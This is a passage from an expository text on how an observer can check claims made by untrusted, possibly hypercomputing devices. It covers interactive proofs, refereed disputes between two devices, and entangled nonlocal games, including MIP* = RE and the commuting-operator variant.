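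A different reply is that "This is a halting oracle" is the simpler hypothesis, since a particular nonstandard model takes much longer to specify, if a finite text can specify it at all. The alternative also doesn't help a sceptic about hypercomputers, because the nonstandard device is a hypercomputer too. These are reasons to find the plain hypothesis more plausible, and how much weight they deserve is a matter for Bayesian reasoning. They don't refute the alternative, because the two devices can agree on every answer the observer can check.

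It is also unclear which hypothesis is simpler. An observer who wants the shortest description of the answers may choose "this is a halting oracle". But "some arbitration oracle is behind these answers" is about as short, and an observer who wants to assume as little computing power as possible has a reason to prefer it, because some arbitration oracles are strictly weaker than a halting oracle.

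## Questioning one device, or two that disagree

Program checkers, described earlier, put random questions to a device, but they assume that its answers don't depend on earlier questions. An interactive proof doesn't need this assumption, because the prover that the verifier questions may remember everything and lie whenever that helps. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, set two conditions:

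- If the statement is true, a prover that follows the rules convinces the verifier with probability close to 1.
- If the statement is false, no prover can convince the verifier except with a tiny probability, whatever it does.

The verifier, here the observer, needs to know nothing about how the prover works and has to trust only its own coin tosses. The coin tosses are essential because without them the prover could work out every question in advance and write down the whole conversation as an ordinary proof. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson (1991), in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, add that the small risk of error is essential too. If the verifier must never accept a false statement, a conversation can prove no more than a short written proof can.

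### Showing that two graphs differ

A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines. If two graphs are the same apart from the names of their points, the device can prove it by giving a list that matches the names. If they differ, nobody knows a kind of short written evidence that would work for every pair. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson found a conversation that does:

1. The observer secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
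2. The observer renames its points at random, which gives a new graph *H*.
3. The observer shows *H* to the device and asks which graph it came from.
4. The observer compares the answer with the coin.

Suppose the device claims that a hexagon differs from a pair of separate triangles. Both graphs have six points and six lines, with two lines meeting at every point, so counting doesn't distinguish them. If the coin selects the hexagon, *H* might have the lines 1–4, 4–2, 2–6, 6–3, 3–5 and 5–1. A path along these lines from point 1 passes through all six points before returning, which can't happen with two triangles, so the device can always give the right answer.

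Suppose the device makes the same claim about two hexagons that differ only in the names of their points. A random renaming of either one is a random hexagon, so *H* contains no information about the coin. The device can only guess, however much computing power or memory it has. It has a 1/2 chance of passing one round and a 2<sup>−20</sup> chance, or 1 in 1,048,576, of passing 20. The observer can send all 20 graphs at once because the coin tosses are independent.

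This also works with a device that answers only halting questions. The observer writes a program that tries every renaming of the first graph, halts if one of them gives *H*, and otherwise loops forever. The program's text contains the first graph and *H* but not the coin toss.

A recording of the conversation wouldn't convince anyone else, since anyone could make up coin tosses and matching answers. In this protocol, the coin tosses also have to stay secret until the device has answered. Interactive proofs in general don't need this secrecy. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed how to turn any interactive proof into one in which the prover sees every coin toss, adding at most two messages.

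An observer can also compare the graphs without the device, which now takes less computation than it once did. *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* (Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz, 2026) gives the first proof that a computer can always do it in *n*<sup>*O*(log *n*)</sup> steps, where *n* is the number of points. This grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. The conversation is still much less work for the observer, who only has to rename points 20 times.

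### Answers too expensive to compute

Interactive proofs work for many questions besides those about graphs. IP is the class of questions for which a prover can establish a "yes" answer through an interactive proof. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, building on a method by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan.

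The method turns logic into algebra. Take the formula "(*x* or *y*) and not (*y* and *z*)", and write 1 for true and 0 for false. The polynomial

*f*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = (*x* + *y* − *xy*)(1 − *yz*)

equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. Adding up *f* over all eight assignments therefore counts the assignments that make the formula true. There are four, but suppose the device claims five. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by 101.

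1. The observer asks for the sum over *y* and *z* alone, as a polynomial in *x*. The correct one is 2*x* + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 1 + 3 = 4. To support its claim, the device has to send something else, such as 3*x* + 1, whose values add up to 5.
2. The observer picks a random *x*, say 10. The device's polynomial gives 31 there, but the correct one gives 21. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so at most one of the 101 choices of *x* would have let the device off.
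3. The device now has to defend 31 as the sum of *f*(10, *y*, *z*) over *y* and *z*. The observer repeats the first two steps for *y* and then for *z*.
4. With random numbers in place of all three letters, the observer calculates *f* directly and compares it with the device's last value.

A false claim leads to another false claim in every round unless the device gets lucky. The chance that it ever gets lucky here is at most 4/101, because *f* has degree 1 in *x*, 2 in *y* and 1 in *z*. Using a large prime instead of 101 makes this chance negligible. For a formula with 300 variables, the observer needs 300 rounds instead of a table with 2<sup>300</sup> rows. The observer can get each polynomial from the device by asking halting questions about its digits.

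Shamir extended the method to all of PSPACE, which includes a limited version of the halting problem. For example, a six-state machine on a stretch of 300 squares has at most 6 · 300 · 2<sup>300</sup> configurations, or about 4 × 10<sup>93</sup>. If it runs for more steps than that without halting or leaving the stretch, it is repeating itself. No computer could run it that long, but a device could convince the observer that the machine halts within the stretch, or that it doesn't. Both are possible because, as Leitsch and colleagues point out, IP = PSPACE implies that a question has an interactive proof for "no" whenever it has one for "yes". The observer's work grows only as a fixed power of the number of squares.

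This gives the practical observer justified confidence in answers that the observer lacks the resources to compute. It doesn't show that the device is a hypercomputer, because a prover needs only polynomial memory to give all the replies, so an ordinary computer with enough time could give the same ones.

It is only conjectured that such answers take too long to compute. Nobody has proved that PSPACE contains problems that a computer can't solve in polynomial time, though this would follow from P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts the probability of P ≠ NP at 96%. He lowered his estimate from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture about how long it takes to solve satisfiability. He raised it to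 96% when both companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP.

### Why one device cannot certify "never halts"

No conversation with one untrusted device can establish "never halts" in every case where it is true, even for the idealized observer, who has no time limit.

Suppose a program V tosses coins, questions the device about a program *p*, and may eventually accept the claim that *p* never halts. If the claim is true, a device that answers well gets V to accept with probability at least 2/3. If it is false, V accepts with probability at most 1/3, whatever the device does. An ordinary computer could then do the following without any device, for *T* = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

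1. Consider only V's first *T* steps. In that time V tosses at most *T* coins and reads at most *T* symbols from the device.
2. List every strategy the device could follow for that long. A strategy is a table that gives the next symbol for each possible conversation so far, and there are finitely many such tables.
3. For each table, go through all 2<sup>*T*</sup> series of coin tosses and work out how often V accepts within *T* steps.
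4. If V accepts more than half the time for some table, stop and report that *p* never halts.

If *p* never halts, some strategy gets V to accept with probability at least 2/3, and V reaches most of those acceptances within some finite number of steps, so the search succeeds. If *p* halts, no strategy gets V to accept with probability above 1/3, so the search never gives a false report. The search would therefore confirm every true "never halts" on an ordinary computer, which Turing's theorem rules out. The argument also covers a device that chooses its replies at random, because at least one fixed strategy does as well as any random mixture.

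The search is infeasible in practice but easy for a tiny conversation. If V reveals one coin toss in each of three rounds and the device replies with one bit each time, the device can face 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 situations. That makes 2<sup>14</sup> = 16,384 strategies to try against the eight possible sequences of coin tosses.

The same search works for any other kind of claim, so anything one untrusted device can convince a computable verifier of is in RE. Conversation therefore lets the idealized observer verify no more than a written witness would, though it saves time.

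For any particular V, we can also write a program that defeats it, much like Gap, the program that no certificate covers. The new program searches for a strategy that would convince V that the program itself never halts, and halts if it finds one. If V meets its error limits, the program runs forever, and not even a halting oracle could convince V of this. The argument assumes that a finite table can approximate the prover's behavior as closely as we like, which may not be true for two separated devices that share entanglement.

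### Two devices, one of them honest

Leitsch and colleagues ask whether one hypercomputer should be allowed to check another. A second device achieves little if the observer simply believes it, but it helps a great deal if the observer can assume that at least one of the two is honest, meaning that it answers every question correctly. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025), in *Refereed Learning*, trace this setting to work by Uriel Feige and colleagues.

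If both devices give the same answer, that answer is correct. If they disagree, the observer asks the device that answered that *p* halts for the halting step, then runs *p* for that many steps. If *p* halts, that device was right. If it doesn't, that device made a false claim, so the other device is the honest one and *p* never halts.

Suppose two devices disagree about Antihydra, a six-state machine that nobody has proved either halts or runs forever. The device that answers "halts" gives a step at which Antihydra stops, and the observer runs the machine to that step and finds it still running. Together with the assumption of honesty, this establishes that Antihydra never halts. The observer has checked only a finite stretch of the run, and the conclusion about the rest depends on the assumption, so this doesn't contradict the limit for a single device.

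The method always finishes if the device gives the step as a complete number. Otherwise the device can stall forever, as it can when the observer questions only one device. The device with extra numbers would stall if it disagreed with a true halting oracle about Check, the program that searches for a contradiction in the axioms.

The observer cannot fairly rule against a device for missing a deadline, because no computable deadline gives an honest device enough time for every program. A deadline limits how many symbols the device can write, and this limits the halting step it can report, even if it writes the step with towers of powers. But no computable rule can set an upper limit on the halting step of every program that halts.

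No method without coin tosses can question two devices that give one-bit answers and always reach the right verdict when at least one device is honest. Suppose there were such a method, with one side defending "halts" and the other "never halts". The side defending the true answer could win against any opponent by answering honestly. By the compactness argument used for the plain halting oracle, all its conversations with opponents would end within some fixed number of questions, so it would have a finite winning plan. A computer could search for such a plan for both sides at the same time. Only one side can have one, so the search would decide the halting problem.

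### Halving a disputed run

Once a device has named a step, the practical observer may still not have time to run the program that far. *Refereed delegation of computation*, by Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013), solves this problem for a client with a weak computer who gives a long calculation to several servers. The client does very little of the calculation and gets the right result as long as at least one server is honest.

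Antihydra's number sequence, which begins 8, 12, 18, 27, is simple enough to show the method by hand. Suppose device A says that the number after 16 steps is 5,166, and device B says 5,163. The observer asks both for the number halfway through the disputed stretch and keeps the half that begins with agreement and ends with disagreement:

| Number after ... | Device A | Device B | Disputed stretch |
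|---|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | 202 | 202 | steps 9 to 16 |
| 12 steps | 1,021 | 1,020 | steps 9 to 12 |
| 10 steps | 454 | 454 | steps 11 and 12 |
| 11 steps | 681 | 680 | step 11 |

Both devices agree that the number after 10 steps is 454. The sequence's rule for even numbers makes the next number 3 · 454/2 = 681, so B is wrong. Finding this took four questions and one multiplication instead of 16 steps. Changing its answers along the way wouldn't have helped B, because every stretch starts with something both devices accept and ends with something they dispute, so the questions must eventually isolate a single step that contains a mistake.

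For a Turing machine, the devices report configurations instead of numbers. Suppose one device reports that a program halts at step 10<sup>12</sup> and the other reports that it is still running then. Forty rounds reduce the dispute to a single step, because 2<sup>40</sup> is about 1.1 × 10<sup>12</sup>. The observer then applies one instruction and sees which device is wrong.

The configurations can be very large, since a machine can use up to a trillion squares of tape in a trillion steps. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum therefore use a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint of, say, 256 bits. The devices hash the squares of the tape in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and continue until a single hash stands for the whole tape. To show what is in one square out of a trillion, a device sends the square's symbol and about 40 hashes that link it to the final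 hash. In *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), the referee carries out the last step using a log, supplied by one of the devices, of what the step reads and writes. The referee either rejects the log as invalid or uses it to calculate the new hash without seeing the rest of the memory.

This version assumes that nobody can find two texts with the same hash, which is reasonable for commercial servers but not for a hypercomputer. There are twice as many 257-bit texts as 256-bit hashes, so at least two of the texts must share a hash. An observer with a halting oracle could find such a pair with 514 questions, one for each bit of the two texts, by asking whether a program that searches for a pair with a given beginning halts. A dishonest device with the same power could use the pair to show different contents under a hash that the honest device had already accepted.

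Canetti, Riva and Rothblum give a second protocol that stays secure however much computing power the servers have. It needs only one round, but it covers a narrower class of calculations, roughly those that many processors can finish very quickly in parallel.

The observer can also avoid hashes by comparing complete configurations, which works well if the machine uses little tape. For the six-state machine on 300 squares, about 311 halvings are enough to cover all 4 × 10<sup>93</sup> possible steps. Each report consists of the state, the position of the head and 300 symbols. If one of the two devices is honest, the observer can settle the question without coin tosses or algebra.

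Halving, like doubling, would still take far too many questions for a run as long as that of the six-state record machine.

For ordinary calculations, though, the method is practical. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum built a prototype called Quin for Windows programs and tested it on cloud servers. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman report that one of the 2013 protocols is now in commercial use, giving competing providers a reason to be truthful.

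With more than two devices, a dishonest one can give the right answer and then lose the dispute on purpose. Suppose a program halts, and a dishonest device says so but names the wrong step. The observer should discard that device but not the answer "halts", which an honest device may also have given. *Dave* (2024), a method for settling disputes among many parties, instead requires each party to commit to its entire run with a single hash and then prove that every later report fits this commitment. A party that has committed to the correct run can then no longer lose the dispute by lying about the details.

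### Disputes with more than one move

Some questions go beyond halting, such as whether a program halts on every input. In logical terms, the claim is that for every input *x* there is a step *t* at which the program halts. The observer can treat such a claim as a game between two players. The verifier argues that the claim is true and chooses a number for each "there is". The falsifier argues that it is false and chooses a number for each "for all". (In this game the verifier is one of the devices, and the observer is the referee.)

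The players move in the order in which the phrases appear:

| Claim | Moves |
|---|---|
| The program halts on input 33. | The verifier names a step. |
| It halts on every input. | The falsifier names an input, then the verifier names a step. |
| It halts on every input above some number. | The verifier names the number, the falsifier names a larger input, then the verifier names a step. |

After the players have chosen all the numbers, the observer runs the program on the chosen input for the chosen number of steps. The verifier wins if the program halts within those steps. The verifier has a winning strategy if the claim is true, and the falsifier has one if it is false. So if the two devices disagree about a claim and the honest one plays well, the winner is right.

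Take a program that receives a whole number *x* and searches for three whole numbers, positive, negative or zero, whose cubes add up to *x*. One device claims that the program halts on every input, and the other denies this. The second device names the input 4. The program will still be running at whatever step the first device then names. The observer doesn't need to know the reason, which is that a cube leaves remainder 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9, and no three of these remainders add up to a number that leaves remainder 4.

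If the first device claims instead that the program halts on every input above some number *N*, the second can reply with 9*N* + 4. This also leaves remainder 4 when divided by 9, so the program never halts on it.

The falsifier has to choose its number well. If it had named 33, the verifier could have won with three 16-digit numbers, two of them negative, whose cubes add up to 33. Andrew Booker found them in 2019 after a long computer search. A second device helps because, as a rival, it has an incentive to find winning moves. An observer with only one device would have to play the other side personally and might never think of one. Proposals for debate between AI systems build on this incentive.

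An observer who can only run programs can referee claims with any number of moves, including claims that no machine with a halting oracle could decide. However, the honest device now has to find good moves as well as give right answers. It can find them by answering questions about the rest of the game, such as whether some move below a given number wins. A device can also stall at every move, and there is no computable deadline for naming these numbers either, since the simplest case is naming the step at which a program halts.

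If the claim limits the size of every number in advance, stalling is no longer a problem. For example, a quantified formula, in which "for all" and "there is" apply only to variables that are true or false, is a game with one short move per variable. Deciding such formulas is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Two rival devices can settle one by playing the game, but a single device has to go through an interactive proof with coin tosses.

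### Collusion and two dishonest devices

All these methods resolve disagreements, so they offer no protection if the devices agree on a false answer. Two devices that answer "never halts" to every question will never disagree. Devices don't have to communicate to give the same false answers. Two copies of the same faulty design would make the same mistakes, as would two devices that follow the same nonstandard model of arithmetic. The observer could try to reduce this risk by getting the devices from rival makers, but has no test that proves they are independent.

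A disagreement between two dishonest devices can also mislead the observer. Suppose one answers that the five-state busy beaver champion halts at step 1,000, and the other answers that it never halts. The observer runs the machine for 1,000 steps, sees that it is still running, and concludes that it never halts, but it does halt much later. The first device could have given the wrong step by mistake or to help the second one win.

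A verdict of "halts" is therefore more reliable than a verdict of "never halts". When the observer sees the program halt, "halts" is correct even if both devices are dishonest. A verdict of "never halts" depends entirely on the assumption that one of them is honest. The observer can't confirm that assumption by questioning them, because no test can verify with certainty that a device is a halting oracle.

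## Questioning two separated devices that share entanglement

The methods of the last section fail if two devices agree on a false answer. An observer who can keep the devices apart can instead send them different but related questions and compare their answers, as police do when they question two suspects in separate rooms.

The devices may also share entanglement. Measurements on entangled particles give correlated results, even if the particles are far apart. Nobody can use these correlations to send a message, but two devices can use them to coordinate their answers in ways that no plan made in advance can match. This could help dishonest devices lie, but it also greatly increases what honest devices can prove.

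### Games for two separated players

In a nonlocal game, the observer picks a pair of questions at random and sends one to each device. The devices may be prepared together, with the rules known in advance, but they can't communicate once the questions arrive. Each sends back an answer, and the rules determine whether they win or lose as a team.

The best-known example is the CHSH game, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. Each device receives a random bit and answers with a bit. The answers must differ if both devices receive 1 and match otherwise.

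Without entanglement, the devices can win 75% of the time by always answering 0. No fixed plan wins in all four cases. If the prepared answers match in the first three, they are all the same, so they also match in the fourth, where they need to differ. Tossing coins doesn't help, since that only mixes fixed plans.

With entanglement, the devices can win about 85% of the time. Suppose they share pairs of photons whose polarizations match whenever both devices measure at the same angle. If the angles differ by *d*, the results match with probability cos² *d*. The devices choose their angles like this:

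| Questions | First angle | Second angle | Difference | Results must | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0° | 22.5° | 22.5° | match | 85.4% |
| 0 and 1 | 0° | −22.5° | 22.5° | match | 85.4% |
| 1 and 0 | 45° | 22.5° | 22.5° | match | 85.4% |
| 1 and 1 | 45° | −22.5° | 67.5° | differ | 85.4% |

The exact value is 1/2 + 1/(2√2), and no quantum strategy does better. Physicists have played games of this kind in laboratories.

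Entangled devices can win some games every time. Quanta Magazine's *Landmark Computer Science Proof Cascades Through Physics and Math* describes one played on a three-by-three grid. One device fills in a row with bits that add up to an odd number, and the other fills in a column with bits that add up to an even number. They win if they put the same bit in the square where the row and column cross. Without entanglement they win at most 8 times in 9, because no complete grid fits the rules, since three odd rows would make the total odd and three even columns would make it even.

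### A game for every program

Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020), in *MIP\* = RE*, showed how to turn any program *p* into a nonlocal game:

- If *p* halts, two devices with enough entanglement can win every time.
- If *p* never halts, no finite amount of entanglement lets them win more than half the time.

MIP\* is the class of questions for which separated, entangled devices can establish a "yes" answer. The theorem implies that this class contains exactly the questions in RE. A single device can convince a practical observer only of answers in PSPACE. Two devices without entanglement can convince the observer of answers in NEXP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time.

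The observer's work depends on the length of *p*, not on how long *p* runs. The six-state record machine fits on one line, so the observer could referee its game despite the machine's enormous running time. The devices also don't have to supply a written proof. If the six-state machine that behaves like a series of coin tosses does halt, they could confirm that it halts, even though nobody has found a proof.

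For any number *n*, Ji and colleagues construct a game from a program that halts after exactly *n* steps. To win it more than half the time, the devices need a number of entangled particle pairs at least proportional to *n*. When *n* is the record machine's running time, this is more particles than the observable universe contains.

### Compressing the observer's work

The proof relies on a procedure that compresses games. It turns a numbered list of games into a new one, in which Game *n* replaces Game 2<sup>*n*</sup> of the old list but takes exponentially less work to referee. If the devices can win the old game every time, they can also win the new one every time. If they can win the old game at most half the time, the same limit applies to the new one.

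For a program *p*, Ji and colleagues define a list of games that refers to its own compressed version. Game *n* has two rules:

1. Run *p* for *n* steps. If it halts, the devices win automatically.
2. Otherwise, play the compressed version of Game 2<sup>*n*</sup>.

The observer plays only the first game on the list. This example starts at Game 1 for simplicity, though the actual construction starts at a larger fixed number. Suppose *p* halts at step 1,000. Game 1 is a compressed version of Game 2, which is a compressed version of Game 4, and the chain continues through Game 16 to Game 65,536. In Game 65,536 the run reaches step 1,000, so the devices win automatically. If the devices can win a game every time, they can also win its compressed version every time, so they can always win Games 16, 4, 2 and 1 as well.

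If *p* never halts, the chain never reaches an automatic win. Compression also sets a minimum amount of entanglement that the devices need to win more than half the time, and this minimum keeps growing along the chain. So no finite amount of entanglement is enough for the devices to win Game 1 more than half the time.

The compression procedure itself has three parts:

- **Shorter questions.** The devices generate the long questions themselves by measuring entangled particles. The results are correlated in the way the game requires, but neither device learns the other's question. Short test questions, some based on the grid game, check that the devices hold the right particles and measure them correctly.
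- **Shorter answers.** The devices don't send their long answers. They encode a proof that these answers would have won, and the observer checks the proof at a few random places.
- **Repetition.** The first two parts make it easier to win with a false claim. Playing several copies of the game brings the limit back down to one half.

In October 2026, a complete proof of MIP\* = RE, written in the proof assistant Lean, appeared in a public registry.

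### Two models of entanglement

A computer can search for strategies that use a finite amount of entanglement, trying larger and larger systems with increasing precision. If some strategy wins more than half the time, the search will find one. Every problem in MIP\* is therefore in RE, so devices that share finite entanglement can't certify every program that runs forever.

However, this search covers only one of physicists' two mathematical models of entanglement. In the tensor-product model, each device has its own system, and a joint state links the two. Either system may be infinite-dimensional, but finite systems can approximate the results as closely as we like. In the commuting-operator model, both devices measure one shared system, which may also be infinite-dimensional. Their measurements need only commute, meaning that the order in which the devices measure doesn't affect the results.

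Every tensor-product strategy also fits the commuting-operator model, because measurements on separate systems commute. Boris Tsirelson, who introduced this comparison, originally claimed that the two models always allow the same correlations, but other researchers noticed that this wasn't obvious. MIP\* = RE shows that the claim is false. The argument uses two algorithms:

1. The search through finite strategies gives a floor, which rises towards the best winning chance in the tensor-product model.
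2. An algorithm by Miguel Navascués, Stefano Pironio and Antonio Acín gives a ceiling, which falls towards the best chance in the commuting-operator model.

If the two chances were equal for every game, an ordinary computer could solve the halting problem by running both algorithms on the game for *p*. The floor would eventually rise above 1/2 if *p* halts, and the ceiling would eventually fall below 1 if *p* never halts. No computer can solve the halting problem, so in some games commuting-operator devices can do better than finite entanglement allows, by a margin that remains however large the finite systems are.

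### A game for "never halts"

Lin (2025), in *MIP<sup>co</sup> = coRE*, proved the mirror image of the earlier theorem. The "co" on the left stands for "commuting operator". For any program *p*, a computer can write down a game with these properties:

- If *p* never halts, two commuting-operator devices can win every time.
- If *p* halts, they win less than half the time.

A polynomial-time observer could therefore become convinced that a program never halts, even if no accepted axioms prove it. The observer could be convinced of this for Antihydra, if it does run forever, and for the 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in set theory.

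The proof again defines a list of games in terms of its compressed version, this time with three rules for Game *n*:

1. Run *p* for *n* steps. If it halts, the devices lose automatically.
2. Otherwise, run the ceiling algorithm on Game 1 for *n* steps. If the ceiling falls below 1, the devices win automatically.
3. Otherwise, play the compressed version of Game *n* + 1.

Rule 2 looks odd, but it never takes effect. If it first took effect in Game 500, for example, the devices could win that game every time, and therefore also Games 499, 498 and so on down to Game 1. But the ceiling algorithm would have just shown that they can't win Game 1 every time.

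If *p* halts at step 1,000, Game 1,000 is an automatic loss, and compression keeps the winning chance below one half in every game down to Game 1. If *p* never halts, the ceiling for Game 1 never falls below 1, because otherwise rule 2 would take effect. The ceiling approaches the best commuting-operator chance, so that chance is also 1. This shows that a perfect strategy exists but doesn't describe one.

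Lin had to prove that compression still works in the commuting-operator model. The proof uses a special class of infinite-dimensional strategies that are similar enough to finite-dimensional ones for the older arguments to apply, but can approximate every commuting-operator strategy.

### Why the search no longer works

A single device can't certify "never halts" in every case, because a computer can search through the device's possible strategies. For the new games, a search through finite strategies can fail, because the lower bound it gives on the winning probability may never rise above one half, even though commuting-operator devices could win every time.

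Each game has finitely many questions and answers, so a computer could instead list tables that give the probability of every pair of answers to every pair of questions. Some tables would win every time, but the computer also has to establish that separated devices could produce such a table without communicating. The ceiling algorithm can rule tables out, but it never confirms that commuting-operator devices could produce a particular one.

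If commuting-operator devices can't win a game, the same algorithm's falling upper bound eventually shows this, so every question in MIP<sup>co</sup> is in coRE. The halting problem is not in coRE, so no system of games can let these devices certify every true "halts" while preventing them from certifying false ones.

What a win tells the observer therefore depends on which kind of entanglement the devices can have. The table gives their best chance of winning:

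| Situation | Ji and colleagues' game for "halts" | Lin's game for "never halts" |
|---|---|---|
| *p* halts, either model | 1 | below 1/2 |
| *p* never halts, tensor-product model | at most 1/2 | at most 1/2 for infinitely many programs |
| *p* never halts, commuting-operator model | 1 for infinitely many programs | 1 |

In both models, repeated wins in Lin's game are evidence that *p* never halts. Repeated wins in the other game are evidence that *p* halts, but only if the devices are limited to the tensor-product model. Commuting-operator devices could win that game for infinitely many programs that never halt. Otherwise, the ceiling algorithm could confirm "never halts" for all but finitely many such programs, which no algorithm can do. Ji and colleagues conjecture that commuting-operator devices could win it for every program that never halts.

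Playing both games doesn't solve this problem, because a pair of devices that wins the game for "halts" and loses the one for "never halts" may have been designed to lose the second.

### How repetition shrinks the risk

Devices making a false claim can win a single round with a probability of up to one half, so the observer plays many rounds. This limit applies to each new round whatever happened in earlier ones, even if the devices store everything and communicate between rounds. Their probability of winning *k* rounds in a row is therefore at most 2<sup>−*k*</sup>.

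Real devices would sometimes make mistakes, so demanding a perfect record could also reject true claims. The observer can allow some losses instead. The last column below is for honest devices that win each round with a chance of 99%:

| Rounds | Wins required | Chance that a false claim passes | Chance that honest devices pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | at most 1 in 1,048,576 | 82% |
| 100 | 100 | at most 8 × 10<sup>−31</sup> | 37% |
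| 100 | 75 | at most 1 in 3.5 million | over 99.999% |

The observer may prefer to send all the questions at once, so that the devices have to stay separated only once. The devices can then base each answer on all the questions, so their chance of winning every copy may not equal the product of the individual chances. Ran Raz proved in 1998 that this chance still falls exponentially as the number of copies grows if the devices share no entanglement. Henry Yuen proved in 2016 that it falls at least polynomially if they do.

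In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced a proof by an AI model that it falls exponentially for every two-player entangled game. Weisstein, in *Quantum Parallel Repetition*, gives the bound for *n* copies as

exp(−*c* · ε<sup>13</sup> · *n* / (ε + ln *K*)),

where the best chance in a single copy is 1 − ε, *K* is the number of possible pairs of answers, and *c* is a constant. Jain (2026), in *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games via Conditional Relative Entropy*, reports that Song soon reduced the power of ε from 13 to 3, and gives another proof of that result. With ε = 1/2, this replaces a factor of 1/8,192 with 1/8. Jain also covers observers who allow some losses. None of these bounds gives a value for the constant, so an observer who wants a definite number should play the rounds one after another.

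These results apply to the tensor-product model. For commuting-operator devices, Lin proved exponential decay for anchored games, in which the observer sometimes replaces a question with a fixed dummy question. This result was enough for the compression procedure.

### An experiment to tell the two models apart

Lin's games are useful for every program only if nature allows entanglement that finite systems can't approximate, so two devices built from any finite number of quantum bits would not be enough. Physicists use the commuting-operator model, for example in the Haag-Kastler axioms for quantum theory, but that doesn't show that nature produces correlations beyond the tensor-product model.

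Ji and colleagues describe a specific nonlocal game that commuting-operator devices can win every time, but that tensor-product devices win at most half the time. If two separated devices won it 100 times in a row, that would be evidence against the tensor-product model, under which the probability of such a streak is at most 8 × 10<sup>−31</sup>.

Ji and colleagues estimate, without proof, that the game needs at most about 10<sup>20</sup> questions and answers. Sending one of 10<sup>20</sup> questions takes only 67 bits. Building devices that can make the right measurement for every question is harder.

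A much smaller game has existed since October 2026. It relies on *Spectral gap, internality of relative commutants, and non-hyperlinear groups* (Alekseev, Liu and Thom, 2026), which proves that finite matrices can't even approximate some groups. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. An AI system running GPT-6 Astra found the original proof from instructions that stated the problem but suggested no strategy.

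Gao, Yu and Zhi (2026), in *An Explicit Counterexample to Tsirelson's Problem via a Linear System Game*, turned the rules of such a group into a list of 1,417,152 equations. Each equation specifies whether the sum of three bits is even or odd, and there are 1,889,684 bits in all. A round works like this:

1. The observer picks a random equation and one of its three bits.
2. The first device receives the equation and answers with values for all three bits.
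3. The second device receives only the chosen bit and answers with its value.
4. The devices win if the three values satisfy the equation and the two values for the chosen bit are the same.

Commuting-operator devices can win every time. Tensor-product devices can't, however much entanglement they have, and Gao and colleagues checked the proof in Lean.

The game is nevertheless a poor experiment, because devices without entanglement almost always win it. Only one equation requires an odd sum. Two devices can answer 0 for every bit, except that the first device changes one of its three values to 1 for that equation. They then lose only if the observer picks that equation and the changed bit, which happens once in 3 · 1,417,152 = 4,251,456 rounds on average.

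The observer would need to see about 59 million rounds without a loss before the chance of this simple plan doing as well fell to one in a million. Even that would not rule out devices with finite entanglement, which might lose far less often. Gao and colleagues prove only that such devices lose at least once in 2<sup>2<sup>50003</sup></sup> rounds on average, a number with more than 10<sup>15,000</sup> digits. An experiment also couldn't tolerate ordinary errors, because devices that failed once in 10,000 rounds would lose about 425 times as often as devices with no entanglement.

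A practical test would need a game with few questions and a large difference between the models. Lin proves that no algorithm can recognize such differences in general. If the two models give the same best chance of winning, the floor and ceiling eventually come close enough to show it. If they differ, the gap never closes, and no general method can confirm this.

Small games can also have uncomputable values. *XOR Games at Full Tilt* (2026) proves that, for a simple class of games with one-bit answers, no algorithm can decide whether commuting-operator devices can win with a chance of at least 3/4. Their best chance of winning may be only slightly below 3/4, so playing a fixed number of times wouldn't settle the question either.

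### What a win would show

If two devices repeatedly won Lin's game for Antihydra while following the rules, the observer would have strong evidence that Antihydra never halts. But the devices wouldn't have shown that they could do the same for other programs, because a fixed pair of measuring instruments might win this one game without computing anything.

If the devices could instead win the corresponding game for every program that never halts, the observer could use them to solve the halting problem with as small a chance of error as the observer liked. The observer would run the program for longer and longer while playing more and more rounds of its game, until either the program halted or the devices had built up a convincing record of wins. A physical process could then do something that no Turing machine can do.

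Losing the game wouldn't refute the devices' claim that a program never halts. If nature allows only tensor-product entanglement, there are infinitely many programs that never halt but whose games can't be won reliably, even by two devices that contain perfect halting oracles. The devices would be right about these programs but couldn't prove it through these games.

### What the observer must take on trust

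The observer no longer has to assume that either device is honest, but has to be sure that the two can't communicate. Otherwise, they could agree on winning answers without any entanglement. The observer has to place them so far apart that a signal travelling at the speed of light couldn't pass between them before they answer, because locked rooms aren't enough for devices of unknown design. If a round takes one second, the devices must be at least 300,000 km apart, about three-quarters of the distance to the Moon.

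The observer's random choices must also be unpredictable. If the devices can predict both questions, they can coordinate winning answers in advance, and the distance between them no longer matters. An observer who picked the questions with an ordinary program would therefore have to keep the program's starting value secret.

Even with secret questions and complete separation, the limit of one half depends on the devices obeying quantum theory. In 1994 Sandu Popescu and Daniel Rohrlich described a hypothetical pair of boxes that wins the CHSH game every time. Each box's answer, taken alone, is a fair coin toss, so the boxes can't send messages. Quantum theory doesn't allow such boxes, but a visitor's device might use unknown physics.

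If the devices could produce any correlations that don't let them send each other messages, an ordinary computer could calculate their best chance of winning any game. If the games still distinguished programs that halt from programs that don't, this calculation would solve the halting problem, which no computer can do. So for some programs, the devices could win more often than the theorems allow and get a false claim accepted.

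## Whether a long record of correct answers earns trust

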